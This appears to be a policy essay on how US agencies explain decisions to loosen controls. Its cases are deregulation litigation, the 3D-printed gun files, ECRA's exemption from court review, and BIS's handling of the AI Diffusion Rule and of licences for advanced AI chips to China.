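Davis Noll was litigation director of the Institute for Policy Integrity, a research and advocacy group at New York University, when she counted the first Trump administration's wins and losses in lawsuits over its policies. She tracked cases from early 2017 to 20 January 2021 through the trade press, legal databases, other organisations' lists and suggestions from the public. She recorded a result when a court decided a case or an agency withdrew its policy after someone sued. The administration won 65 of 278 cases, or 23%. It won 13 of the 79 cases about deregulation, or 16%, where deregulation meant any action that reduced restrictions or requirements. It did worst in cases about rules that only delayed an earlier rule, winning 6%.

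Earlier studies had found that agencies win around 70% of the time. Those studies mostly left out policies that agencies had withdrawn, but leaving them out of Davis Noll's count raises the administration's win rate to just 26%. The judges' politics explain only part of the result, since the administration won 45% of its cases even when the judges were appointed by Republican presidents, compared with 16% when they were appointed by Democrats.

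The exact figures depend on how one counts. The Institute for Policy Integrity's *Roundup* counts each policy once, even if several courts ruled on it, and gives 57 wins and 188 losses once later changes are included. Brookings' *Examining some of Trump's deregulation efforts* cites an earlier version with 58 wins and 200 losses. The institute also filed briefs in several of the cases it counted, so its figures call for some care, although wins and losses are usually hard to misreport.

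A more serious limit is that people choose which policies to challenge. Dimenstein, Goodson and Szeto, in *Analyzing Major Rules in the Courts*, avoided this problem by starting with all 1,870 major rules that agencies issued from 1996 to the end of the first Trump administration. Major rules are those with the largest economic effects. Opponents had challenged only 397 of them. Among the challenged rules that reached a judicial opinion, courts fully upheld 31% of the Trump administration's and 63% of the Clinton administration's. The Trump administration did unusually badly by this method too, but opponents left about 72% of its major rules unchallenged.

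These figures also do not measure how often officials lost because they gave poor reasons. In the largest group of losses that Davis Noll found, agencies had exceeded the powers Congress gave them, which no explanation could have fixed. Other agencies had skipped public comment. She did find repeated failures to explain, especially where an agency had earlier found that a rule's benefits exceeded its costs, then ignored those benefits when it repealed the rule.

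Her data also suggest that the threat of review does not reliably improve officials' reasoning. If it did, agencies should have learned from their early defeats. But the cumulative win rate reached 25% in the spring of 2019 and was back at 23% when the administration left office, and the procedural mistakes continued throughout. Courts stopped many badly explained loosenings but seem to have done less to deter officials from attempting them.

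Davis Noll deliberately left out individual decisions not to enforce a rule, and suits that judges dismissed because they could not review the decision. For AI controls, this is the most important omission. The 16% covers only deregulatory actions that got a hearing or that an agency backed down from before one, not actions that could never get a hearing.

### Repealing rules without asking

In April 2025 the second Trump administration tried a faster method. The White House's *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations* (2025) listed ten Supreme Court decisions and told agencies to look for regulations that conflicted with them. If a regulation was unlawful on its face, agencies were to repeal it without public notice or comment, under the APA's "good cause" exception.

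That exception applies when notice and comment would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". The memorandum argues that keeping an unlawful rule is plainly against the public interest, and that comments are unnecessary where a Supreme Court ruling requires the repeal. The second argument works if the ruling does settle the matter. But the public would often want to comment on whether a decision about one regulation makes a second one unlawful, and an agency that has already labelled the second one unlawful won't hear the objections until somebody sues.

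The memorandum still requires reasons, but changes who must give them and for what. An agency that repeals a rule must attach a "brief statement" of why the good-cause exception applies. An agency that decides to keep a rule it had flagged as possibly unlawful must send a one-page explanation to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews regulations. The White House's *Guidance Implementing the President's Memorandum Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations* (2025) set a deadline of 21 May 2025 for the one-page explanations.

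This is close to the opposite of a duty to explain loosening, because officials must justify keeping a safeguard to the White House instead of justifying its removal to the public. In Stiglitz's study of government contracts, officials moved away from the option that required a justification. If officials respond the same way here, they will repeal some rules partly to avoid defending them.

The memorandum did not change the APA, so judges can still decide whether an agency had good cause and whether its reasons were adequate. Bloomberg Tax's *Loper Bright Doesn't Allow Abuse of the 'Good Cause' Exception* (2025) predicted that the shortcut would cause more legal trouble than it was worth. Overall win rates are a poor test of that forecast because they cover disputes of every kind. According to the legal news site Above the Law, President Trump and his administration won 41% of their cases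 in district courts, 45% in appeals courts and 84% in the Supreme Court.

Just Security's *The Trump Administration's Deregulatory Playbook* reported after a year that the administration was aggressively cutting environmental, health and consumer safeguards, often on unprecedented legal theories. Experts quoted in Government Executive's *Experts say Trump inflated his deregulation numbers* (2026) thought the administration had exaggerated how much it had cut. But they expected its changes to the rulemaking process to last, including exceptions to some of the slower steps.

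### The gun files

At the end of 2012, Defense Distributed, a company run by Cody Wilson, posted files online for making guns on a 3D printer. The State Department controls exports of weapons and related technical data through the US Munitions List. It told the company that posting such files counted as exporting them, because foreigners could download them, and that the company might have broken the law by doing so without permission.

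The company sued in Texas in 2015, arguing among other things that the controls violated its right to free speech. Government lawyers replied that the files would let anyone with a suitable printer make a working gun that metal detectors might miss, and that terrorists could use such guns in assassinations. The government won in the trial court and on appeal. In April 2018 its lawyers were still telling the Texas court that national security was at stake.

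Later that month the department agreed to settle. It promised to propose a rule taking the files off the Munitions List, to lift the control in the meantime, and to send the company a letter approving publication. The proposed rule, published on 24 May, did not mention 3D-printed guns. Comments closed on 9 July, and the settlement became public the next day. On 27 July the department issued the letter and the temporary change, which it described as "in the interest of the security and foreign policy of the United States".

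Eight states and the District of Columbia sued three days later, and others soon joined them. Judge Robert Lasnik of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington blocked the change while he considered the case, then ruled for the states in *State of Washington v. United States Department of State* (2019).

The judge first found that the department had broken its duty to notify two congressional committees 30 days before removing any item from the Munitions List. Its lawyers argued that the files were not an "item" because the list named only broader categories, but he pointed out that the department had formally decided the list covered them.

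He then considered the department's reasons. The department said a review had found that small-calibre guns gave the United States no "critical military or intelligence advantage". But its own regulation only required items with such an advantage to be on the list, and did not say that everything else should come off. Congress had also told the department to consider world peace, national security and foreign policy, and the department more or less admitted that it had looked only at military and intelligence advantage.

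Finally, the judge applied *Fox*. The department had made detailed findings about undetectable guns, terrorism and the laws of other countries. "Against these findings, the federal defendants offer nothing," he wrote. The department had not analysed what publication would do, answered the public comments that raised the danger, or acknowledged that it had changed its position. Defense Distributed suggested that the government had wanted to avoid violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech. That might have been a respectable reason, but the department had not relied on it, so the judge could not either. He cancelled the letter and the temporary change without deciding whether the stated reasons were pretextual.

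The victory may have come too late to contain the files. Defense Distributed later said it had put them online as soon as it received the letter, before the judge could intervene. Carmakers can still install airbags after a court restores the rule, but nobody can reliably recall gun files or AI model weights once strangers have copied them. When loosening a control can't be undone, requiring officials to publish their reasons in advance is much more useful than letting them publish on the day they loosen it.

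### The second attempt

The State Department tried again in January 2020, taking the files off the Munitions List by a final rule, and the Commerce Department placed them under its own export controls. This was less clearly a loosening than the first attempt, because Commerce had added a provision to keep the files under control even when someone posted them online. Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia thought the new arrangement had large loopholes and sued, and a trial judge blocked the State Department's rule as it applied to the files.

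In the Ninth Circuit's *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021), two of the three judges held that the courts should not have heard the case. The arms-export statute bars judicial review of "the designation" of items as defence articles. The states argued that this covered adding items to the list, not removing them. Judge Ryan Nelson answered that the President's power to remove items came from the same word, because Congress had authorised the President to "designate" articles and had never separately authorised removal, yet officials had been removing items for decades. If "designate" included removal when the statute granted the power, he reasoned, it had to include removal when the statute barred review.

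Judge Robert Whaley dissented. In 1981 Congress had required advance notice to its committees only for removals, and when it barred court review in 1989 it mentioned only designations. He thought it made sense to treat the two differently, because a manufacturer should not be able to escape a weapons control by suing, but a court could usefully stop an arbitrary decision to lift one. In his reading, Congress wanted to "err on the side of regulation".

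The majority replied that Congress uses reporting requirements for its own purposes and that they have little bearing on the role of courts. The majority's argument about the word "designate" is tidier, but Judge Whaley's is more interesting for AI policy, because he gives a reason for requiring more of officials when they loosen a control, and because the 30-day notice shows that Congress has sometimes required more of them.

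He also noted that about 3,000 people commented before the settlement became public, only a small fraction of whom mentioned the files, and that over 106,000 emails arrived afterwards. He doubted the State Department's candour and thought the settlement, not a long review of the Munitions List, was the main reason for the rule. The majority noted that the proposals had given interested people notice and that the department had answered their objections by relying on Commerce's new controls. Because the majority held that the rule was unreviewable, nobody decided whether the department's answer was good enough.

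The two gun cases are not a clean comparison, because the agencies had published more of an explanation by 2020 than in 2018 and might have won even if the court had reviewed it. But the result changed because of jurisdiction. The Ninth Circuit called the earlier view that removals were reviewable a mistake, so the 2019 challenge would probably fail in the same courts today.

### What the export-control exemption removes

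All three judges agreed about the Commerce Department's half of the arrangement, which matters more for AI because Commerce acts under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), the same statute that BIS uses for chips. Under section 4821(a) of Title 50, functions exercised under the Act "shall not be subject to" a list of sections in Title 5, which contains the APA. The list includes nearly all the provisions that made the airbag case possible.

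| Sections that do not apply | What they normally provide |
|---|---|
| 551 | Definitions of terms such as "agency" and "rule" |
| 553 | Public notice, comments and a published statement of a rule's basis and purpose |
| 554 to 557 | Procedures for formal hearings and decisions |
| 558 and 559 | Limits on sanctions, procedures for licences, and the APA's relation to other laws |
| 701 to 706 | The right to sue, and the test of whether an action was arbitrary |

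Section 552, the Freedom of Information Act, is not on the list, but another part of ECRA keeps licence applications confidential unless the government decides that releasing them is in the national interest.

The Ninth Circuit explained that losing sections 701 to 706 is so damaging because nobody can sue the federal government without its consent, a principle called sovereign immunity. Section 702 gives that consent for most challenges to agencies, but it doesn't apply to functions under ECRA, so the states had no consent to rely on. The judges described Commerce's actions under the Act as "in effect, judicially unreviewable".

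This goes much further than the APA's exception for a "military or foreign affairs function", which exempts agencies only from the requirements of section 553. A court can still review the agency's action under section 706 to decide whether it was arbitrary. The State Department has claimed this exception for the Munitions List since 1954, though it invited comments on the gun rule anyway. The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether the claim was valid.

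Commerce also invited comments on its gun rule, although ECRA did not require it to. It had first proposed to rely on its existing regulations, but it added the provision about files posted online in response to objections. This suggests that publishing a proposal can improve a decision that no court may review. The evidence is weak, though, because by then the states had beaten the State Department in court over the same files, and officials could not be sure that judges would not intervene.

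### Which lawsuits remain, and what they could do about AI chips

Without relying on the APA, a challenger can still claim that officials violated the Constitution or that they exceeded the powers Congress gave them (acting *ultra vires*). In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA employee pursue constitutional claims even though the APA gave him no way to challenge the decision itself, and it said that Congress must be very clear if it wants to bar such claims. In 2022, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., considered an *ultra vires* claim by Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, that BIS had no power to put it on a trade blacklist over alleged forced labour. The court refused to suspend the listing, because a challenger making this kind of claim must show that officials plainly broke a clear limit in the statute.

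Suppose BIS raised the performance threshold below which American companies may sell AI chips to China without a licence. Critics might say that BIS had ignored its own finding that such chips helped a foreign military, and had never considered allowing only older models. Arguments like these won the airbag case and the first gun case, but under section 4821(a) a judge would dismiss them without considering whether they were true. The critics would have a stronger case if Congress had banned sales to a named buyer and BIS had approved one anyway, because they could point to a clear limit. An exporter could also sue if BIS had refused it a licence to punish its political speech. Neither suit would require BIS to give a good explanation of its chip policy.

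Even without the exemption, critics would need a plaintiff with standing, meaning someone who has suffered a concrete injury that the decision caused and a court can remedy. In the 2019 gun case, the states could cite violence and the evasion of gun laws within their borders. The danger from a chip sold abroad is spread across a whole population and depends on what the foreign buyer does with the chip. An American company that could not get enough chips because its supplier was exporting them might have a better case for standing, though its grievance would have little to do with security.

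The exemption covers new restrictions as well as loosenings, so a chipmaker that thinks a restriction is arbitrary cannot challenge it under the APA either. But the chipmaker knows what the restriction costs it and can afford to lobby officials and Congress, while the people a loosening puts at risk may not know that it has happened.

Under ECRA, Congress is mainly responsible for questioning BIS, using the advance explanations that the President must give its committees. The gun files show the risk of relying on that. In 2018 the State Department skipped a similar notice to Congress, and the states could enforce that duty only because Judge Lasnik believed he had the power to hear their case.

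## The AI Diffusion Rule, set aside by press release in 2025

BIS set aside the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 without amending any regulation, so even ECRA's requirement that BIS explain amendments to congressional committees probably did not apply. The rule stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, while BIS's enforcement staff had instructions to ignore it.

### What the rule would have required

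The rule sorted countries into three tiers for chip exports. The law firm Steptoe, in *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, counted 19 low-risk destinations and 25 embargoed ones, including China, with all other countries in a middle tier. American companies could have exported advanced chips more or less freely to the low-risk tier and effectively not at all to the embargoed tier. They could have exported only a limited amount to the middle tier, which included many friendly countries.

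The rule also created a new control on the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations, a very large amount in early 2025. Companies would have needed authorisation to export these weights. They also had to treat some training runs as a warning sign and check whether the finished weights could go to a country for which an export licence was required. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), BIS also meant the rule to limit China's access to computing power in data centres abroad.

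BIS gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule's requirements, and until January 2026 for the rest. Several large American technology firms strongly and publicly criticized the rule, though some AI companies supported it.

### The release of 12 and 13 May 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted two days before the deadline. It wrote on a web page dated 13 May that the Commerce Department had "announced a rescission" of the rule, but in a PDF linked from that page and dated a day earlier, it wrote that the department had "initiated" one. The law firm Akin, in *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), noted on 16 May that BIS had published an updated release, which may explain the two wordings. The difference matters because only "initiated" makes clear that the repeal was unfinished. Commerce later argued that it had only initiated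 the repeal, and so had not yet done anything for Congress to review.

The instruction to staff not to enforce the rule changed things in practice, and BIS did give reasons. It wrote that the new requirements would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier. It called the previous administration's AI policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive". Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes another statement, in which BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one.

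The complaint about second-tier countries is the best of these reasons because it is specific and allied governments had protested. But it applies only to the limits on chips for those countries, and has no bearing on whether companies should need permission to send the weights of their strongest models abroad. The reasons given for the airbag repeal also addressed only part of the rule.

A reasoned repeal would also have had to address BIS's own findings. BIS did not explain in the release whether it now thought the intelligence assessment behind the rule was wrong, or right but outweighed by the cost to industry. A court applying *Fox* would have expected that explanation.

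The outgoing administration had issued the rule in its last week in office without first taking comments, and no company yet had to comply with most of it, so a new government could reasonably want time to think. But BIS could have gotten that time by publishing a short postponement, and it presented its decision as a rejection of the rule rather than a pause.

### Why a lawsuit was unlikely to work

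Exporters relieved of a burden have little reason to sue. Anyone who wanted the rule enforced would have faced the precedent of *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). In that case, prisoners sentenced to death by lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from executing people with drugs it had not approved for that use. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to take enforcement action.

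Justice Rehnquist, who had defended part of the airbag repeal two years before, wrote for the Court that an agency cannot pursue every violation. It has to weigh its staff and money, its chances of winning and its other priorities, and judges are badly placed to do this for it. He added that an agency that declines to act is usually not coercing anyone.

These reasons fit a decision about one violator better than they fit BIS's policy. BIS had decided not to enforce this rule against any exporter, rather than choosing which exporters to pursue first. The Court left open whether judges could review a general policy so extreme that an agency was abandoning its statutory responsibilities. A challenger could have argued that BIS's policy was that extreme, but BIS had a decent answer. It was still enforcing its older chip controls, and Congress had never ordered it to adopt the Diffusion Rule.

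No court was likely to get that far, because ECRA's exemption from the APA removes the government's consent to most such suits.

### How GAO decided that a press release was a rule

On 19 November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked GAO whether the release was a "rule" under the CRA. If it was, Commerce should have sent it to Congress before it took effect. GAO asked Commerce for its views in December, received them at the end of January and decided on 12 May 2026, a year after the release.

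GAO first separated the planned repeal from the non-enforcement policy. Commerce argued that nothing in the release was final, citing a test that a federal appeals court uses to decide when an agency's action is ripe for a lawsuit. GAO replied that the test concerns when private parties may sue, while the CRA concerns Congress's oversight of agencies. But GAO agreed that the repeal was not yet a final action for Congress to review, because Commerce had not taken the steps needed to repeal the rule.

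GAO treated the non-enforcement policy differently. Commerce called it a notice to the public about how it would use its internal discretion. GAO looked for a process in which BIS's instruction to staff not to enforce the rule could be a preliminary step, such as a draft open for comment, but found none, so the instruction was BIS's complete decision.

GAO then applied the CRA's definition of a rule, which comes from the APA. The release was an agency statement because Commerce was using its own statutory powers, not just passing on a presidential order. It applied generally because it covered every company subject to the Diffusion Rule. It also had future effect and implemented a policy.

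That left three exceptions. The CRA doesn't cover rules of "particular applicability", meaning those addressed to a named party and its circumstances, but BIS had named nobody. It also doesn't cover rules about an agency's internal management or personnel, but BIS was mainly offering relief to industry. The third exception, for an agency's own procedures, was the difficult one. It applies only if the procedures don't substantially affect the rights or obligations of people outside the agency. GAO accepted that an instruction to enforcement staff is procedural, so the outcome depended on whether the instruction had such an effect. GAO compared the release with several of its own earlier decisions.

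| Agency action | Exempt as procedure? | GAO's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department policy of prosecuting all illegal entry | Yes | Illegal entry was already an offence; prosecutors only changed their priorities |
| End of a programme that made migrants wait in Mexico for their hearings | Yes | Existing law still determined who could be admitted |
| Twelve-month easing of penalties for missed student loan payments | Yes | Borrowers still owed the payments, and interest kept accruing |
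| Credit union regulator's withdrawal of a duty to report overdraft fee income | No | Credit unions lost an obligation and had an incentive to change how they used fees |
| BIS's refusal to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | No | The licensing requirements no longer functioned in practice |

Commerce had weakened its own case by telling GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties". GAO quoted this as evidence that the policy was more than an internal matter. This is a small example of Schauer's point that people who give reasons commit themselves. Having justified its policy by how much it would help companies, Commerce could not easily maintain that the policy barely affected them.

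The student loan decision is harder to reconcile with the result. Borrowers still had a legal duty to pay and exporters still had a legal duty to get licences, but in both cases officials had suspended the consequences of not doing so. GAO distinguished the two because the loan policy was temporary and the Education Department kept telling borrowers who could pay to do so, whereas Commerce treated its rule as if it no longer existed. That difference is real, but an agency could exploit it. If BIS had announced a twelve-month grace period and encouraged voluntary compliance, it might have had a much better claim to the exception.

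### What the CRA demands

If Commerce had complied, it would have sent Congress and the Comptroller General a copy of the release, its effective date and a "concise general statement". This statement does not have to give a rule's basis and purpose, as the APA's "concise general statement" does, so an agency can comply by describing what it has done. BIS's press release had already explained more than that.

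Submission would have let Congress use the CRA's fast procedure, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate, as the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Congressional Review Act* (2026) explains. A successful resolution cancels the rule and stops the agency from reissuing it in "substantially the same form". But the President must sign the resolution, or two-thirds of each house must override his veto. Presidents seldom want to cancel what their own officials have just done, so the CRA is most useful to a new administration that wants to undo its predecessor's late rules.

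GAO cannot make an agency submit anything. A passage quoted by the American Energy Alliance (2025), an advocacy group, describes GAO's role as advisory, though Congress has traditionally treated a GAO finding that something is a rule as if the agency had submitted it, which starts the 60 days. Senators follow GAO selectively. In 2025, GAO concluded that federal waivers for California's vehicle emission standards were not rules. The Republican whip, John Barrasso, said that GAO's "bureaucrats" could not dictate what the Senate did, according to a statement on the Senate Republican Leader's office website.

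A GAO finding can still lead to a vote. In August 2025 GAO decided that the health department had made a rule when it dropped an old promise to take public comments on certain decisions. That December the Senate agreed, with 50 votes in favour, to take up a resolution against the change, according to USQuery's *Motion to Proceed to S.J.Res. 82* (2025). The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress* (2026) records the opposite result five months later, 48 to 52, on a resolution against a consumer agency's withdrawal of a rule about protecting members of the armed forces. That vote took place the day after GAO's decision on AI chips.

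### What happened to the rule

Warren had GAO's decision printed in the Congressional Record (2026) on 18 May. There seems to have been no resolution against the press release afterwards, and therefore no vote. After the decision, the law firm Pillsbury reported that GAO had confirmed BIS had not submitted the release, and that BIS had not said whether it would.

Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the AI Diffusion Rule, because it was still law and the government has five years to bring a case under ECRA. A company could argue that it had relied on the press release, but the release might not bind a later administration. The lack of a proper repeal was therefore a problem for the companies BIS wanted to help, as well as for people who wanted the rule kept.

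Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported that BIS sent a final rule for White House review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March. Official listings had linked that rule to a partial repeal. BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), whose summary states that the rule "has never been enforced".

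The repeal was one part of that document. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS removed most of the old rule, including the control on model weights. It kept an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of a control on foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. It also added new restrictions, including a licence requirement for chips going to data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The press release about the new rule, BIS (2026), described these restrictions but did not mention the repeal.

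The new data-centre control makes the May 2025 release harder to defend, because limiting China's use of foreign data centres had been one aim of the rule BIS set aside eighteen months earlier. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, American export controls had not previously barred data centres from giving remote access to customers in countries where exporting the chips themselves required a licence. BIS now wrote that such access could help train models for use in weapons development and cyber-espionage. If officials had been required to go through the earlier rule part by part, they might have kept something like this control in the meantime, though they might equally have decided that their other guidance was enough.

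Bundling also limits what Congress can do, because a disapproval resolution cancels a whole rule. Legislators who wanted the model-weight control back would have to vote down the new data-centre restrictions as well. BIS published the rule too late in the session for a full review period, so the Congress that meets in January 2027 should get a new review period once the rule is submitted.

### A published suspension without a reason

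BIS loosened another control in 2025, this time using the legal form that the press release lacked. The Entity List is a register of foreign organisations that American companies generally need a licence to supply. On 30 September, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the list's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations, to stop those organisations from buying through subsidiaries. Six weeks later, BIS suspended the rule for a year.

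BIS published the suspension in the Federal Register (2025), with its legal basis and the dates each change would take effect and lapse. It estimated that companies would file 245 fewer licence applications, and that each application form takes 29.7 minutes to complete. It did not explain why it was suspending the rule. The closest it came to a reason was a promise to "continue to evaluate" national security and foreign policy interests during the suspension. It had received public comments on the Affiliates Rule but wrote that it had not considered them.

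Miller & Chevalier attribute the suspension to trade negotiations with China, so the reason was hardly a secret. On 5 March 2026, Warren and six other senators introduced *Senate Joint Resolution 112* (2026) to cancel the suspension. The resolution went to the Senate's banking committee and seems never to have reached a vote.

BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), published on 9 November, prolonged the suspension past its first year, to 10 January 2027, again without giving a reason or considering the comments. China extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 American organisations the same day. Asked by the media, its commerce ministry said it was carrying out what the two governments had agreed in their latest trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

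If BIS had written the same thing, Congress could have asked what the United States was getting in return and whether that was worth letting listed companies buy through their subsidiaries. Officials would also have had to explain what would happen to the control if the talks failed. BIS may have reasonably preferred not to discuss a live negotiation in a regulation, but one sentence about the trade talks would have revealed only what newspapers had already printed.

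### Triggering a duty by form or by effect

A duty to give reasons whenever an agency publishes a rule is easy to administer, because anyone can see whether a rule exists, but it is also easy to avoid. BIS stopped applying the AI Diffusion Rule for eighteen months without publishing a repeal, and it complied with every formality for the Affiliates Rule without giving a reason. What triggers the duty and what the explanation must contain therefore have to be decided separately.

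GAO's decision shows how a duty to publish reasons could depend on a policy's effect. GAO considered whether companies' obligations had changed in practice, regardless of the document's "press release" label. But someone has to make that judgment, and GAO made it almost six months after Warren's request. GAO also had no power to make Commerce comply. Its decision would have been more useful if officials had been required to make the same judgment before the policy began, and if GAO could have corrected them quickly.

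Even the CRA's test does not depend only on a rule's effects, because it exempts rules of particular applicability. If BIS lifts a requirement for every exporter, it must send Congress a report, even if little was being exported. But a BIS letter allowing one chipmaker to sell a million chips to one buyer is probably exempt.

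## Licences to sell advanced AI chips to China, 2025 to 2026

In January 2026 BIS published a rule setting out when it would consider letting American companies sell advanced AI chips to China. By 11 May it had approved sales of 879,868 chips. The public learned that number only in November, when a committee of the House of Representatives released it, and BIS's reasons for the individual approvals still don't seem to be public.

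### An announcement, then a rule

The Biden administration began restricting sales of AI chips to China in 2022. According to *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report, the administration feared that the chips would strengthen China's military and erode the American lead in AI. BIS applied a presumption of denial to licence applications for the better chips, meaning it normally refused them.

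On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could now ship its H200 chip to "approved customers in China" if the United States received 25% of the sales, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips stayed off limits.

BIS published its rule on 15 January 2026, without a draft or a comment period, and it took effect the same day. Nvidia had already applied on 19 December 2025 to export 445,000 H200s to the Chinese internet company Tencent, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026).

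The president announced the outcome more than five weeks before BIS published an explanation. Lerner and Tetlock's experiments suggest that people asked to explain a decision already made mostly defend it instead of rethinking it. Nobody outside the government knows what BIS's staff thought in those weeks, but in the published rule they discuss no alternative to the president's policy.

They also don't mention the 25%. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains how the government collects it. A company that makes the chips abroad must first bring them into the United States, pay a 25% import duty, and then export them under its licence. BIS's rule fits this route, because it offers case-by-case review only for exports from the United States and requires a laboratory there to test the chips first. (The Constitution forbids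 taxes on exports, which may be why the government charges the money on the way in.)

BIS said the testing was meant to verify the chips' performance. Someone who read only the rule would not learn that sending the chips through the United States also raises revenue. Nobody has shown that revenue was the real motive, but the president had made the payment a condition of the sales, so one would expect BIS to mention it when explaining why it was allowing them.

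### The reasons BIS gave

BIS argued for the change in a few sentences of the rule, which fills about five pages of the Federal Register (2026). It wrote that American policy recognises the need to maintain technological superiority, and that the change was "necessary to ensure the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI.

BIS did not explain how selling chips to a rival maintains that leadership. It could have argued that the sales would pay for research into better American chips, or that they would keep Chinese developers on American hardware and deprive Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei of customers. Because it committed to neither argument, critics had little to test. If it had made the second, they could have checked whether Chinese companies buy American chips in place of Huawei's or buy every chip they can get from both. If they are buying everything available, the sales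 add to China's computing power without doing Huawei much harm.

BIS cited no evidence about China. It gave no estimate of how many chips Chinese factories could make, no intelligence assessment and no forecast of what buyers would do with the H200s. Its estimates concern paperwork: it expected 100 more licence applications a year, taking 28.3 hours to complete. (At the 29.7 minutes per application that BIS gives elsewhere in the rule, they would take 49.5 hours.)

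In the procedural notes at the end of the rule, BIS claimed, again without offering support, that the rule's "primary direct benefit is to improve national security" and that a presidential order on deregulation therefore did not apply to it.

### The conditions

BIS was much more specific about what exporters had to do. To get case-by-case review, they had to meet conditions that address several dangers, at least indirectly.

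| Condition | What the exporter must provide | The danger it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Volume cap | Figures showing that it will send China at most half the processing power it has sold to American customers in the same chip | China gaining too much computing power relative to the United States |
| American supply | Data showing that no American order will wait and that the sales will not take factory capacity from similar or better chips for Americans | A shortage of chips at home |
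| Independent testing | A certificate from an American laboratory with no stake in the sale | An exporter sending a more powerful chip than it described |
| Customer checks | The buyer's screening procedures and a list of its remote users in China and several other countries | Military or weapons developers using the chips, including over the internet |
| Security | A description of the buyer's physical security | Theft or diversion |

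Each chip model's volume cap rises with its American sales, counted from the model's launch to the date of the application. Nvidia would have needed to sell at least 890,000 H200s to American customers for the 445,000 in the Tencent application alone to fit under such a cap.

BIS wrote that it wanted to prevent China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. A cap like this probably serves that aim fairly well, since American companies can also buy newer chips that Chinese companies cannot. But the dangers BIS had described a year earlier in the AI Diffusion Rule, such as cyberattacks and amateurs developing weapons, do not depend on which country has more chips.

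The customer checks are more relevant to those dangers. Exporters must confirm that the chips are not for military users or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify that the buyer will not give military users remote access, or pass the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone BIS doesn't know about. However, an exporter in California mostly has to get this information from the buyer. BIS promised to check the certifications routinely "using any methods it deems appropriate", which could mean inspecting data centres in China or only making telephone calls.

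The laboratory test is harder to fake because the laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, may earn only its fee from the export, and chooses its own sample from each batch. But the test can only confirm a chip's capabilities before export.

BIS also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations in most other countries. It would therefore consider an application to send H200s to a company in Beijing, but would normally refuse an application to send them to the same company's operations in Malaysia. BIS didn't give a reason for this difference, though there may be a good one.

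### How the rule fares as a change of policy

BIS met the first requirement of the *Fox* test, which is to acknowledge the change. It said in the first sentence of its summary that it was moving from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. This was more candid than its press release about the AI Diffusion Rule.

BIS did much worse at addressing its earlier findings of danger, which it did not mention. It could answer that it had not contradicted those findings, and so owed no detailed explanation, because exporters still needed licences and the conditions managed the risk. That argument is reasonable but incomplete. BIS had normally refused to license these chips, so it would have to explain why certifications from exporters now made them safe enough to sell.

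BIS would also have to explain why it set the limits where it did. The new policy covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations, and with memory that transfers less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS named the H200 and a rival chip, AMD's MI325X, as examples. It did not explain why a chip just below these limits is acceptable and one just above them is not, and officials may simply have chosen limits that would include those two products. BIS also did not discuss limiting exporters to weaker chips, although Inquisitr notes that Nvidia and AMD had re-engineered some products to comply with the 2022 restrictions. NHTSA lost the airbag case because it similarly failed to discuss an obvious alternative.

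The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stated in the rule that the Export Control Reform Act exempted it from the Administrative Procedure Act, so no court could review the rule under the ordinary test. A court that did might well have sent it back. BIS still published its conditions in great detail, because exporters needed to know how to qualify. But it could be as brief as it liked about why the sales were safe, which was what the public wanted to know.

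### How BIS decides licences, and who can see them

An exporter applies to BIS for permission to send a certain number of chips to a named buyer. BIS consults other government agencies, and together they decide whether to approve the application. The exporter learns the result, but the public normally does not, because section 1761(h) of ECRA protects the information in licence applications from disclosure.

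There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. An application shows who a company's customers are, how much they want to buy and what the company has sold elsewhere, all of which its competitors would like to know. The case for hiding BIS's own reasoning is weaker, although a frank explanation of why officials trust a buyer could reveal commercial secrets or intelligence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023) that it honours requests for protected information from the chair or ranking member of a congressional committee or subcommittee with relevant jurisdiction. The ranking member is the senior member from the minority party, so the minority can request licensing records even if the majority does not want to see them.

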